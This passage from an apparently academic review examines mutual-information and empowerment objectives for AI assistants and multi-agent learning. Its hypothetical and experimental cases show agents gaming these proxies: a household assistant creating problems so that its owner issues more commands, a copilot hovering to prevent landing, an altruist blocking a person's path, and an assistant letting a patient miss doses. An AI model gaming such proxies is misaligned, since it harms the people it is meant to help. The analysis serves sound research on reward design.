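In a further task, the first agent received a private signal indicating which half of the circle the second agent should be in. The first agent gained a point for every step the second spent there and lost one for every step it spent elsewhere. The second agent received no external reward. Without the information reward, the second agent did not cooperate. With it, the first agent learned to steer the second to the correct half, using their interaction as a reward. Performance fell when Fernando and colleagues removed the reward for impressionability, so that both agents were rewarded only for influencing each other.

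Fernando and colleagues describe this result as both guiding and manipulating, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. The second agent went where the first wanted because it was rewarded for being influenced. It was equally well off in either half of the circle, so the task could not show what would happen if the first agent benefited from sending it somewhere harmful.

### A helper and a jailer

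A person in a hall walks towards the left or right door, choosing each equally often. A helper sees which way the person is going and opens that door. A jailer in the helper's place would lock it. In both cases, the other party's action reveals which door the person chose, so the mutual information between the choice and the action is 1 bit.

| Other party | Mutual information with the person's choice | How often the person gets through |
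|---|---|---|
| Helper opens the chosen door | 1 bit | Always |
| Jailer locks the chosen door | 1 bit | Never |
| Caretaker opens one door by coin toss | 0 bits | Half the time |
| Caretaker leaves both doors open | 0 bits | Always |
| Caretaker keeps both doors locked | 0 bits | Never |

The amount of dependence therefore does not show whether the person gets through, since it can be high or zero under both perfect help and perfect obstruction. An agent rewarded for mutual information would rather act as the jailer than leave both doors open.

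As with the swapped doors, exchanging the labels "open" and "lock" doesn't change the measure. A user's commands also carry the same amount of information when an interface permutes its controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of relabelling.

The same problem arises when the AI influences the person. A shouted warning and a shouted threat both change what people do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* notes that the reward of Jaques and colleagues applies whether or not the influence benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues also warn that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. Their box test included an action that frees a trapped agent but, as they describe it, none that traps a free one, although trapping an agent would also change its behaviour.

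### What made the influence cooperative

In the symbol version of Jaques and colleagues' experiment, the symbols probably helped mainly because of the listeners' incentives. Listeners were rewarded for their movements only through the game, so they had no reason to act on a symbol unless doing so tended to bring them apples. A speaker could therefore gain influence only by sending useful symbols. In Cleanup, the best results came when the speakers' own apples did not count toward their reward for choosing symbols, so the speakers' interest in the game cannot explain why the symbols helped. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were influenced more by others also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

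Fernando and colleagues attribute this communication to a reward that all the agents shared, but Jaques and colleagues gave each agent only its own points. The listeners were protected because they could ignore symbols and learn from repeated meetings which ones were worth heeding. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that speakers might have reason to lie if they met a listener only once. The protection is also missing wherever influence does not need the other party's consent, as with the person in the hall, who cannot choose to ignore a locked door.

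In Cuervo and Alzate's experiment, every agent earned its own apples, and the game rewarded everyone for restraint. Groups without the information term played the same game for the same apples and ended up fighting, so the term made some difference. It seems to have helped agents find a coordinated way of playing, while the apples determined which ways were worth keeping. The information term alone might have favoured something else, because it measured what an agent saw of its neighbours one step later, and shooting a neighbour reliably changes that.

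More mutual information between agents is not always better, even when they fully share a reward. In *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022), two agents must work together to rescue one of three animals. The team scores 11 if both go to animal A, 7 for B and 5 for C, but loses 30 if one goes to A and the other to B. Two existing methods that maximise correlation settled on B or C more often than the paper's own method did. Rescuing B or C could even show more correlation than rescuing A, by the measures those methods used. Once two agents have learned to go to B together, a reward for correlated behaviour discourages them from trying A.

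Li and colleagues' remedy was to store the better-scoring episodes separately from the rest. Their method raises mutual information, which they measure between the state of the world and the team's joint action, in the better-scoring episodes and lowers it in the others. The task score thus determines whether the method encourages or discourages dependence.

An attacker can exploit the dependence between agents' actions. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) starts with the mutual information between an attacker's action and a team member's next action. It removes the part that reflects the team members' effect on the attacker, because that part rewards the attacker for going along with them, and uses the rest to disrupt the team. Whether an agent should be easy to predict also depends on who is predicting it. *Learning to Share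 and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses information measures to train agents to reveal their goals to partners and hide them from rivals.

More recent work on teams defines success by a task reward and treats mutual information as an aid to learning. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus for an agent's effect on its surroundings to the team's shared reward. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) measures the mutual information between agents' actions only as a diagnostic and chooses between reward functions by task score alone, so that agents do not optimise a proxy. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that methods which simply add such a bonus to the reward are often brittle to tune.

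### A parameter that runs from foe to friend

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, define friendliness with the term that mutual information leaves out. An agent chooses an action x and its environment, which may be another agent, chooses z. The agent's payoff is U(x, z). Each side has a habitual strategy Q and may move to a new strategy P, at a cost that grows with the distance between them. Ortega and Legg combine these in one objective:

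J = E[U(X,Z)] − (1/α) · D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) · D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. The agent chooses its strategy to maximise J, and α sets how freely it can depart from habit. The parameter β describes the environment. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J, which makes it a friend. If β is negative, the environment minimises J and is a foe. The size of β sets how far the environment can adapt to the agent. At zero it keeps to its habits whatever the agent does, so it is indifferent. The environment's best response is

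P(z) ∝ Q(z) · exp(β · U(z)),

where U(z) is the payoff the agent can expect if the environment chooses z. A friend shifts probability towards choices that suit the agent, and a foe shifts it away from them.

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with a slot machine that has two levers and hides a prize behind one of them in each round. The machine's habit is to put the prize behind lever 1 in 40% of rounds. It can respond to the player's strategy but does not see the pull itself in advance. Their formula gives the player these chances of winning:

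| Machine | β | Player tosses a coin | Player always pulls lever 1 | Player always pulls lever 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very adversarial | −2 | 50% | 8% | 17% |
| Adversarial | −1 | 50% | 20% | 36% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 64% | 80% |

A player who tosses a coin wins half the time whether the machine is friendly or adversarial, because a friend cannot help a random strategy and a foe cannot exploit it. Predictable players gain from a friendly machine and lose to an adversarial one. In another experiment, players chose among four levers whose payoffs varied by different amounts. With a friendly enough machine, a player did best with a more variable lever, even one with a lower average payoff, because a friend can shift a variable payoff upwards more easily.

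The slot machine also gives a numerical example of the helper and the jailer. Suppose the player is equally likely to commit to either lever, and the machine receives that choice as input before it places the prize. The mutual information between the player's lever and the prize's position is 0.15 bits for both the friendly machine (β = 1) and the adversarial one (β = −1), because changing the sign of β only swaps the machine's responses to the two levers. But the player wins 72% of the time with the friendly machine and 28% with the adversarial one.

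Ortega and Legg give mutual information a narrower role. They show that the costs in J become mutual information terms when averaged over the background knowledge that lets the two sides anticipate each other. These terms measure how much of that knowledge each side uses. They also suggest testing whether an environment is reacting to an agent by estimating the mutual information between the agent's private strategy and the environment's response, given the agent's action. A value above zero means that the environment has information about the strategy, but it doesn't determine the sign of β.

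β resembles the weight that Guckelsberger and colleagues placed on the player's empowerment in their games, where its sign separated companions from enemies. Their weight multiplied the player's options, whereas Ortega and Legg's β acts on the player's payoff, so the model requires knowing what the player wants, a requirement that empowerment was meant to avoid. β also describes the machine's attitude rather than how much the player benefits. For a player who always pulled lever 2, an indifferent machine that put the prize behind that lever in 90% of rounds would be worth more than the friendly machine in the table. Ortega and Legg propose that an agent could estimate β from past interactions, but the agent would have to assume that the environment's attitude doesn't change between rounds.

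## An interface trained to make a user's commands matter

Someone who controls a prosthetic hand with electrical signals from their muscles needs software that turns those signals into movements. Engineers normally design this translation by hand, train it on examples of the user attempting known tasks, or adjust it using a reward for success. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, asked whether an interface could learn the translation without any of these methods. They compared the problem to meeting an intelligent alien without knowing what it wants, what its signals mean or how it would show approval. Their method, the mutual information-maximising interface (MIMI), scores an interface by how much information the user's commands share with what happens in the world. Jaques and colleagues could train both the senders and the receivers of their symbols, but here the sender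 is a person with their own goals, and the designers can train only the interface.

### Swapped keys

At each step, the user sees the state of the world s and gives a command x. The interface turns the command into an action, and the world moves to a new state s′. One part of the objective measures how much the command affects the new state:

I(x; s′ | s) = H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′).

This is the information the command gives about the next state to an observer who already knows the current one. It is high when the user gives varied commands and each has a recognisable effect. Like the effective empowerment of some later assistants, it measures the influence the user has through the commands they actually give.

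Suppose a person moves a cursor with two keys and, from a given position, wants to go left as often as right. Each press determines where the cursor goes, so the term is worth 1 bit. It is still worth 1 bit if the interface swaps "left" and "right", as with the swapped doors, because each press still determines the outcome. Reddy and colleagues identify this fault themselves, using the example of a keyboard whose keys are shuffled at random. Shuffling preserves the information because each key still types exactly one character, but few people would find the keyboard easy to use. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the shuffled keyboard as a one-step case of their general theorem on relabelled goals.

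### The repair and its assumption

Reddy and colleagues added a second term, for the information between the state and the user's command:

I(s; x) = H(x) − H(x | s).

Reddy and colleagues assume that people give noisier commands through unintuitive controls. In their example, a user has typed "banan". On a familiar keyboard the next press is almost certainly "a", so the command is easy to predict from the state. On a shuffled keyboard the user may hesitate, try several keys, or press one at random under time pressure, which makes the command harder to predict. H(x | s) measures this noise, and the new term subtracts it. The term also includes H(x), the overall variety of commands, because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating the user into giving the same command every time.

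The full objective is the sum of the two terms:

R = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′) = I(x; (s, s′)).

The noise H(x | s) cancels out of this total because it lowers the new term and raises the original one by the same amount. When every command has a distinct effect, H(x | s, s′) is zero, so the total is H(x).

For example, suppose the user wants to move the cursor to a target that appears to the left or right of it equally often, and the state includes the target's position.

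| Keys | User | State and command | Command and next state | Total | Moves towards the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Knows the keys | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always |
| Swapped | Slips one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | Nine times in ten |
| Swapped | Presses at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | Half the time |
| Swapped | Has not noticed the swap | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Never |
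| Swapped | Has mastered the swap | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always |

The new term alone would rank the normal keys above a layout that leaves the user guessing, but the sum gives every row the same score. A bad layout scores lower only if it also reduces the overall variety of commands or makes their effects harder to recognise.

Even on its own, the new term depends on the assumption about noise. A user who has mastered a bad layout gives commands as regular as those of someone with a good one. If the interface switched to a better layout, the user would fumble at first, and the score would drop even though the layout had improved. A user who cannot see where the cursor goes may consistently press the wrong key. Noise can also have causes unrelated to the controls, such as a tremor or tiredness. If the state does not show what the user wants, someone who wants different things in the same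 situation looks just like someone who is confused.

### How the interface and the user adapt

The interface does not know how the user chooses commands or how the world responds, so MIMI estimates the score from recorded examples. It uses a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(x; (s, s′)) ≥ E[T(x, s, s′)] − E[exp(T(x̄, s, s′) − a(s, s′)) + a(s, s′) − 1].

T and a are the outputs of two small neural networks, and x̄ is a command drawn at random from elsewhere in the recording. Training raises T for commands paired with a change of state in the recording and lowers it for the random substitutes, while a sets a baseline for each change. If the user always gives the same command, the real and substituted examples are identical, and the bound cannot exceed zero.

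A network can memorise a small sample, so MIMI computes the final score on examples held back from training. It also stops training after 1,000 steps, usually before the estimate has settled, to avoid keeping the user waiting. Reddy and colleagues accept rough estimates because they only need to know which interface scores higher.

The interface starts with random settings. The user attempts tasks with it for ten episodes, and MIMI calculates the score. A statistical model then predicts the scores of untried settings, and MIMI uses the predictions to choose the next interface. The user also learns. In the cursor experiment described below, people improved over the ten episodes with a fixed interface, though they took longer and performed worse at the end with random interfaces than with the ones MIMI chose.

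### Scores and success in earlier experiments

Reddy and colleagues first checked whether the score predicts success. They used 540,000 time steps of data from four earlier projects. People in those projects had typed or controlled a simulated robot arm with their gaze, or had used a keyboard to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Each project had compared a fixed interface with one that learned to assist the user, and recorded how well people did.

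The score predicted success in four of the five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean identical rankings). In all five, people did best with the interface that had the highest average score. This is a less demanding test, because the typing task had only three conditions to choose from and one of the Lunar Lander data sets had only two.

In the other Lunar Lander data set, the correlation was at first strongly negative. The assistant kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands, so the commands had little effect on the next state. But a player who doesn't crash can influence the rest of the game. Reddy and colleagues therefore measured the information between a command and a later state. When they set the delay to 1,000 steps, the length of the longest possible game, the correlation became positive.

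They found this delay by comparing the scores with the players' actual success, which the designer of a new interface would not know. They describe having to choose the delay as the main limit on the method's generality. As with the time horizon in empowerment, the designer has to decide in advance how soon a person's choices ought to matter. The wrong delay here would have penalised an assistant for preventing crashes.

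### Learning to use a rotated mouse

To test whether an interface that maximises the score helps people, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a random target. The interface rotated their mouse movements by a fixed angle. In one phase, each participant used five random angles for ten episodes each, and in the other they used MIMI for up to 300 episodes. The order of the phases was balanced across participants.

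Within 30 minutes, MIMI found angles that kept the cursor much closer to the target, on average, than the random angles did. Performance approached that of a program that always moved the cursor straight to the target. Across users and angles, the rank correlation between score and performance was 0.87. On a seven-point scale, participants gave MIMI higher average ratings for improving over time (5.83 against 3.33) and for feeling in control (4.92 against 4.08), but the difference in feeling in control was not statistically significant.

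The study compared MIMI only with the random angles, so it does not show how MIMI would compare with a method that maximises control alone. Participants also had up to six times as many episodes with MIMI as with the random angles, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

Away from the edges of the screen, a rotated mouse is like the swapped keys, because every command still has its own effect. Given the cancellation in the formula, all angles should have scored similarly, but the scores differed. Users with awkward angles sometimes got stuck at the edge, where different commands can have the same result. Regular behaviour may also have been easier for the briefly trained estimator to recognise. Reddy and colleagues scored only the sum of the two terms, so their results do not show whether the repair caused the difference.

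MIMI usually settled on a rotation near 0 degrees, which left the mouse's movements unchanged, or near 180 degrees, which reversed them. Participants could cope with the reversed mouse by aiming away from the target, and one wrote that a 90-degree rotation was the hardest. The method had removed the angles that confused people but kept a reversal they could learn to compensate for.

Reddy and colleagues also tried a harder problem with a single expert user, the paper's first author, who played Lunar Lander by moving his fingers in front of a webcam. The interface used eight adjustable numbers to convert the distances between his thumb and fingertips into thrust. After 200 episodes he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed. No gesture fired the left thruster without also firing the main engine, but he learned to descend by alternating that combination with the right thruster.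 This shows that a person can work around a gap in the controls, but he knew how the method worked, so his success is weak evidence that others could do the same.

### Signals from the machine to the person

The same problem appears when the machine has the information and the person has to act on it. In *LIMIT*, Christie and Losey (2023) trained an interface to maximise the mutual information between a person's actions and information available only to the interface, such as the location of a lost phone. They note that the interface might show a blue light when the phone is on the right and a red one when it is on the left, while the person interprets the colours the opposite way. The person's movements would then be completely determined by the phone's location but always lead away from it.

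Christie and Losey leave the correction to the person, who can see that the phone isn't there and change how they read the lights. The interface gives more weight to recent data so it can follow such changes. In a simulated driving task, it led to fewer collisions than a baseline that could observe the driver's reward. The interface could work without observing that reward only because the simulated driver observed it and adjusted its responses to increase it.

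A later project tried to rule out confusing signals from the start. Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, give the example of a self-driving car that uses a roof light to show how aggressively it drives. An interface trained on mutual information alone might use full brightness for aggressive, half brightness for defensive and darkness for anything in between. They subtracted a penalty for departing from patterns that people expect:

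I(a; θ | s) − D(π ‖ P₀).

Here a is the person's action, θ is the hidden information, π is the interface's rule for choosing signals, P₀ describes the expected pattern, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The pattern tested with people requires opposite signals for opposite meanings. In a study with 15 participants, people searching for a hidden target ended up closer to it with this interface than with LIMIT or a reward-based method. The interface's advantage in a driving task was at the edge of statistical significance.

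This repair does not depend on how noisy the user is, but it requires someone to know what people expect. It also does not prevent the reversal. If bright means aggressive and dark means defensive, swapping the two still gives opposite signals for opposite meanings, so the penalty is the same. Christie and colleagues intend this, because people differ over which reading is natural and the interface is meant to adapt to each person.

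### What the user supplies

In the cursor experiment, the user could immediately see the effect of each command and try again without penalty. The objective rewarded controls with varied and recognisable effects, and the user worked out how to use them to reach a goal. Under those conditions, an interface can help without being given the goal, because the user knows it and keeps correcting the result. If the first command were irreversible, or the user could not see its effect, an interface that reversed the controls would do harm while scoring just as well on the objective.

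The interfaces in these experiments could do little besides change the mapping between commands and movements. A general-purpose system with the same objective would have other ways to raise its score. Even if a household assistant carries out every request perfectly, H(x) is close to zero when its owner is comfortable and rarely asks for anything, just as it is for a user who has given up on a frustrating interface. If the assistant kept turning off lights, misplacing things and changing the temperature, the owner would have to give many different commands. The assistant could obey each one immediately, so causing more problems would raise its score.

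## Assistants trained to widen another agent's options

Besides translating a person's commands, an assistant with its own body, or its own character in a game, can move obstacles, open doors and fetch things. Between 2020 and 2024, three projects trained such assistants with a reward for another agent's ability to affect the future. Channel capacity is slow to compute, so each project replaced it with a faster measure. The substitutes were the spread of the positions the other agent might end up in, the entropy of its future, and the mutual information between its actual actions and later states.

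### Counting outcomes instead of guessing the goal

Du and colleagues, whose assistant counted only the human's empowerment, give the example of a robot that controls four doors around a person. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal may open the wrong door. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens B and C, and gains nothing more by opening the other two. In training, the assistant's reward is

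R = R₀ + c · E,

where E is the human's empowerment, c is a weight, and R₀ covers aims that do not depend on the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions.

They first tested this on a grid where heavy blocks hem in a simulated human, who walks greedily towards a goal. The assistant can push the blocks but is not told the goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct final arrangements of human and blocks. The rival method, goal inference, updated the probabilities of a list of candidate goals after each of the human's moves. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the human in the centre of the grid and a block on each side.

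| Assistant | Human reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The human then waited beside the block, giving the assistant no further evidence about the goal, until the trial timed out. The empowerment assistant did not guess a goal, so it could not get stuck on a wrong one, but it took nearly twice as long as an assistant with a short, correct list of goals. When the human began in a corner behind two blocks, the methods performed more similarly, and goal inference succeeded in at least 90% of trials even with a bad list. Du and colleagues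 chose starting positions in which the human was trapped because help matters most there. In those positions, almost any goal requires the same help, so they also suit a method that ignores goals.

### Sharing control of a lunar lander

For a study with people, Du and colleagues needed a faster calculation, so they simulated ten random continuations from the current state and used the variance of the final positions in place of empowerment. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, whether or not the person controls them. Suppose a gust of wind carries a person three metres left or right at random. The variance is 9, but the person has no influence over the outcome and therefore zero empowerment. A person who can choose to stand still or step one metre either way has 1.58 bits of empowerment, but the variance under random choices is only 0.67. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the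 proxy assumes noise is small and equal everywhere.

They used it in Lunar Lander, with a copilot that could override the player's command when it rated another command better by a set margin. The copilot's input included the player's last 20 commands but not the landing site. Its reward R₀ depended on landing at the right place, so training used the player's goal. The experiment therefore tested whether the spread term helped a copilot that was already learning from success, not whether the term could guide a copilot by itself.

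Twenty participants played 50 games with each copilot, in balanced order. They landed successfully in 33% of games when the copilot's reward included the spread term and 17% when it did not. With the term, they also agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings of their own control rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but the increase was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some participants explained in comments that the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but took away some control of the side thrusters. Most players could work with that.

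Du and colleagues set the weight on the spread term to 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and comparing success with simulated pilots. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. Landing ends the game, which leaves no variety of possible positions, so an assistant that mostly maximises variety has a reason to avoid the outcome the player wants. R₀ corrected this only because the designers knew that players want to land.

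### Altruism as preserving choice

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, removed the other agent's reward from the altruist's training signal. They propose that an agent acts altruistically by giving another agent more choice, and they measure choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent can reach within a given number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the other agent's state n steps later:

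EC = H(S at time t+n | s).

Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action:

IC = H(A at time t | s).

Entropic choice is at most the logarithm of the number of reachable states. It equals empowerment if each action has one certain result and the other agent reaches all of these states with equal probability. Otherwise it may underestimate empowerment, because the agent habitually favors some states, or overestimate it, because entropic choice doesn't subtract H(S|A), the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. For example, if every door leads to one of two rooms at random, entropic choice is one bit, but empowerment is zero because the choice of door doesn't affect which room a person reaches.

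Immediate choice takes the least computation because it needs only a model of how the other agent picks its next move. An agent with a pursuer close behind has one sensible direction to run, so its next move is predictable. When the pursuer is far away, the agent can safely go anywhere, and its next move has higher entropy. But the entropy may also be high because the agent is confused. The term that Reddy and colleagues added to penalise bad controls subtracts this same entropy, on the assumption that noisy commands are a sign that a person is struggling. Researchers in the two projects therefore interpret the same behaviour in opposite ways, and entropy alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

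Franzmeyer and colleagues tested altruists on grids with doors and dead ends, in a foraging game, and in a game of tag where the altruist can protect another agent from pursuers. They also trained other helpers explicitly to cooperate, using the reward of the agent being helped. They report that the altruists, which were not given this reward, performed about as well as these helpers and sometimes better. In tag, a helper rewarded only for preventing captures gets no signal until a capture occurs, while a measure of choice can change each time a pursuer comes closer. The altruists' advantage is then that they learn faster, and it depends on the other agent's choice and success rising together, as they do when that agent is trying to escape.

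### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, kept the subtraction that entropic choice leaves out but gave up the maximum in the definition of capacity. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and later states, with the assistant present. Let a be the person's action in state s, and let s⁺ be a state some random number of steps later. The information at one moment is

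I(a; s⁺ | s) = E[ log ( P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ) ].

The assistant maximises a discounted sum of this quantity over time. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, sets both the discount and how far ahead s⁺ lies. The sampling procedure steps forward from the present and stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average.

The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely the later state is after this action with how likely it is after whatever the person usually does in this situation. Either probability is hard to estimate directly when a state is a picture of a kitchen, so Myers and colleagues estimate the ratio by contrastive learning, which trains a program to tell real pairs from mismatched ones.

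1. The person and the assistant act together, and the program records what happens. It draws many moments from the recording and pairs each with a state from later in the same run.
2. Three neural networks turn these into lists of numbers. One, φ, receives the state and both agents' actions. Another, φ′, receives the state and the assistant's action only. The third, ψ, receives the later state.
3. Training raises the inner product of φ and ψ (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up) when the moment and the later state belong together, and lowers it when the later state comes from a different pair. It does the same for φ′ and ψ.
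4. After enough training, the product of φ and ψ approximates log [P(s⁺ | s, both actions) / P(s⁺)], apart from a constant. The product of φ′ and ψ approximates the same expression without the person's action.
5. Subtracting the second product from the first cancels P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the later state. What remains is the logarithm of how much the person's action changed the odds of that state.
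6. The assistant receives this difference as its reward, improves its behaviour, and generates new recordings, from which the networks learn again.

As an invented example, suppose soup is cooking in 10% of later states in the recordings. Given the present situation and what the assistant is doing, the chance that soup will be cooking later is 20%, or 60% if the person has just added an onion. The first product is log₂(0.6/0.1), or 2.58 bits, and the second is log₂(0.2/0.1), or 1 bit. The difference is 1.58 bits, because the onion tripled the chance of soup. An assistant that would have made the soup regardless of the onion would receive no reward for it.

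Leaving the assistant's action out of φ and φ′ made learning worse, especially on harder problems. Myers and colleagues suggest that including the action removes a source of noise, because without it the networks cannot distinguish changes caused by the person from changes caused by the assistant.

### A lower bound on the person's reward

Myers and colleagues also asked when this objective helps people get what they want. They model a person who has some reward function, unknown to the assistant, and who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the reward the person can expect after the action. The higher β is, the more reliably the person picks the best action. Their theorem states that for γ close enough to 1,

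√E ≤ (β/e) · J.

The person's expected reward, J, is at least (e/β) · √E, where E is effective empowerment, measured with natural logarithms, and e is about 2.718. J is on a scale from 0 to 1 and is averaged over all the reward functions the person might have. Myers and colleagues believe this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward.

The proof has two main steps. First, over a long enough horizon, a person's actions cannot share more information with the distant future than with the person's reward function. Second, if the person chooses as the proof assumes, their actions can reveal much about the reward function only if their choices affect the reward. Someone who expects the same reward from every action chooses at random, which reveals nothing about the reward function.

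The result is a lower bound, so an assistant's designer can't conclude from it that raising E will raise the person's actual reward. With β = 3, raising E from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the guaranteed reward from about 0.29 to 0.50, but the person's actual reward could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without contradicting the theorem. The guarantee also weakens as β grows, because someone who chooses very precisely shows a preference even between options that are almost equally good.

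The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the possible reward functions are uniformly distributed, so that on average no state is more desirable than another. Myers and colleagues note that other distributions would need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want, but making that correction would require the knowledge of human values that the method is meant to do without. The second assumption is that the person can eventually reach every state from every other. This excludes death, extinction and any other irreversible loss, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

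The proof also changes what effective empowerment means. As γ approaches 1, the state moves so far into the future that the person's present action stops affecting it. The action and the state remain related only because the person pursues the same goal throughout, and that goal influences both. At that limit, effective empowerment measures what an action reveals about the goal, which is closer to the goal revelation of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues than to control.

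### Blocks and kitchens

Myers and colleagues tested their method on the block-pushing task of Du and colleagues. With two blocks, it learned more slowly than the older method but eventually did about as well. With five, seven and ten blocks, it did clearly better, and the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

They then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters share a kitchen. The "human" was a program trained to imitate recorded human play. They compared the method of Du and colleagues with the random assistant and with an assistant that inferred the human's reward from behaviour.

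| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment gave the best score in all three kitchens, between 21% and 40% above the random assistant, but the baselines were weak. In the cramped room, random movement beat both other methods, one of which cut the score from 69 to 5 and must have been getting in the way. Myers and colleagues did not report an assistant trained on the real cooking reward, so the table does not show how much help was possible. Franzmeyer and colleagues made that comparison in their own, simpler games.

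In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the trained assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, even though a second pot was already nearly full. The assistant earned its reward by giving the human's action more effect, which finishing the fuller pot by itself would not have done.

### How far ahead to look

Each method requires the designer to choose a horizon, and in one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid tests this choice decided whether the altruist blocked the other agent's path. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a closed room of five cells by five has a dead-end alley, one cell wide and four long, opening from the middle of one side. In two steps, a person can reach 13 cells from the centre of the room but only 3 from the end of the alley. An altruist that looks two steps ahead would gain by standing in the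 entrance and keeping the person out, even if the person's goal were in the alley. In ten steps, the person can reach all 29 cells from anywhere. An altruist with that horizon has no reason to block the alley, since doing so would put four cells out of the person's reach.

Myers and colleagues also found that an assistant that chose the most empowering action at each moment, ignoring later rewards, did far worse than one that planned ahead with γ = 0.9. But a longer horizon is harder to learn, because the effect of one action is harder to distinguish from the effects of many others. At γ = 0.9, states more than fifty steps away account for only 0.5% of the samples. The theorem requires γ to be close enough to 1 but does not specify how close, so it does not establish that its guarantee applied to the assistant in these experiments.

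### Options that nobody uses

Myers and colleagues describe the reliance on actual behaviour as an advantage because it lets the program learn from recordings of what people do, without modelling what a more capable person could do, and directs help towards states the person seems to want. The hall with two doors and a room one metre to either side shows how this differs from the other measures. Du and colleagues' variance measure simulates random actions for the person, while the other measures, except capacity, use the person's real habits.

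| Doors and person | Capacity | Variance | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work, chooses evenly | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both work, always left | 1 bit | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Lead to a random room, chooses evenly | 0 bits | 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both locked, tries each evenly | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

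Effective empowerment is the only substitute that never exceeds capacity, so it does not count chance or futile effort as control. The second row shows its error. If the right-hand door is a fire exit and there has never been a fire, the person's use of it adds nothing to the score. An assistant could therefore wall it up without penalty, although the variance measure would register the loss.

Later writers have not always kept capacity and effective empowerment distinct. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses effective empowerment to study what happens to a bystander whom the assistant's objective leaves out. It compares two people locked in separate rooms and attributes more effective empowerment to the one with a key, even if that person never uses it. The key does increase that person's capacity, but under the formula of Myers and colleagues it adds nothing to effective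 empowerment if it is never used.

### From these simulations to general-purpose assistants

Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people. Their assistant learned by trial and error, had to observe the human's actions, and saw the same state of the world as the human. They warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could exploit the measure. They also note that the objective may conflict with goals that reduce later options. For example, having a child limits where a couple can travel, but an assistant should not prevent them from having one.

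A general-purpose assistant would also control how much of daily life depends on what a person does. Suppose it can dispense a daily medicine either automatically or only when the patient presses a button, which the patient remembers to do nine days in ten. The automatic dispenser scores 0 bits on both measures because the dose arrives whatever the patient does. The button has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a capacity of 1 bit. An assistant trained only to maximize either measure would therefore install the button and let the patient miss one dose in ten. In Overcooked, the same incentive produced useful deference because the human was already trying to cook and the assistant's share of the work mattered less than coordination.

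Two developments since 2024 have changed the outlook for these methods. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) carried the effective-empowerment objective over to assistants built on language models, which work in far wider settings than a grid or a kitchen. And Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, made it practical to estimate potential empowerment, the kind based on capacity, in worlds where earlier methods failed. Their program learns a set of skills, each a way of behaving that reacts to events, and trains them so that later states reveal which skill the agent was using. If Z is the skill and s the starting state, then

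E(s) ≥ I(Z; S⁺ | s),

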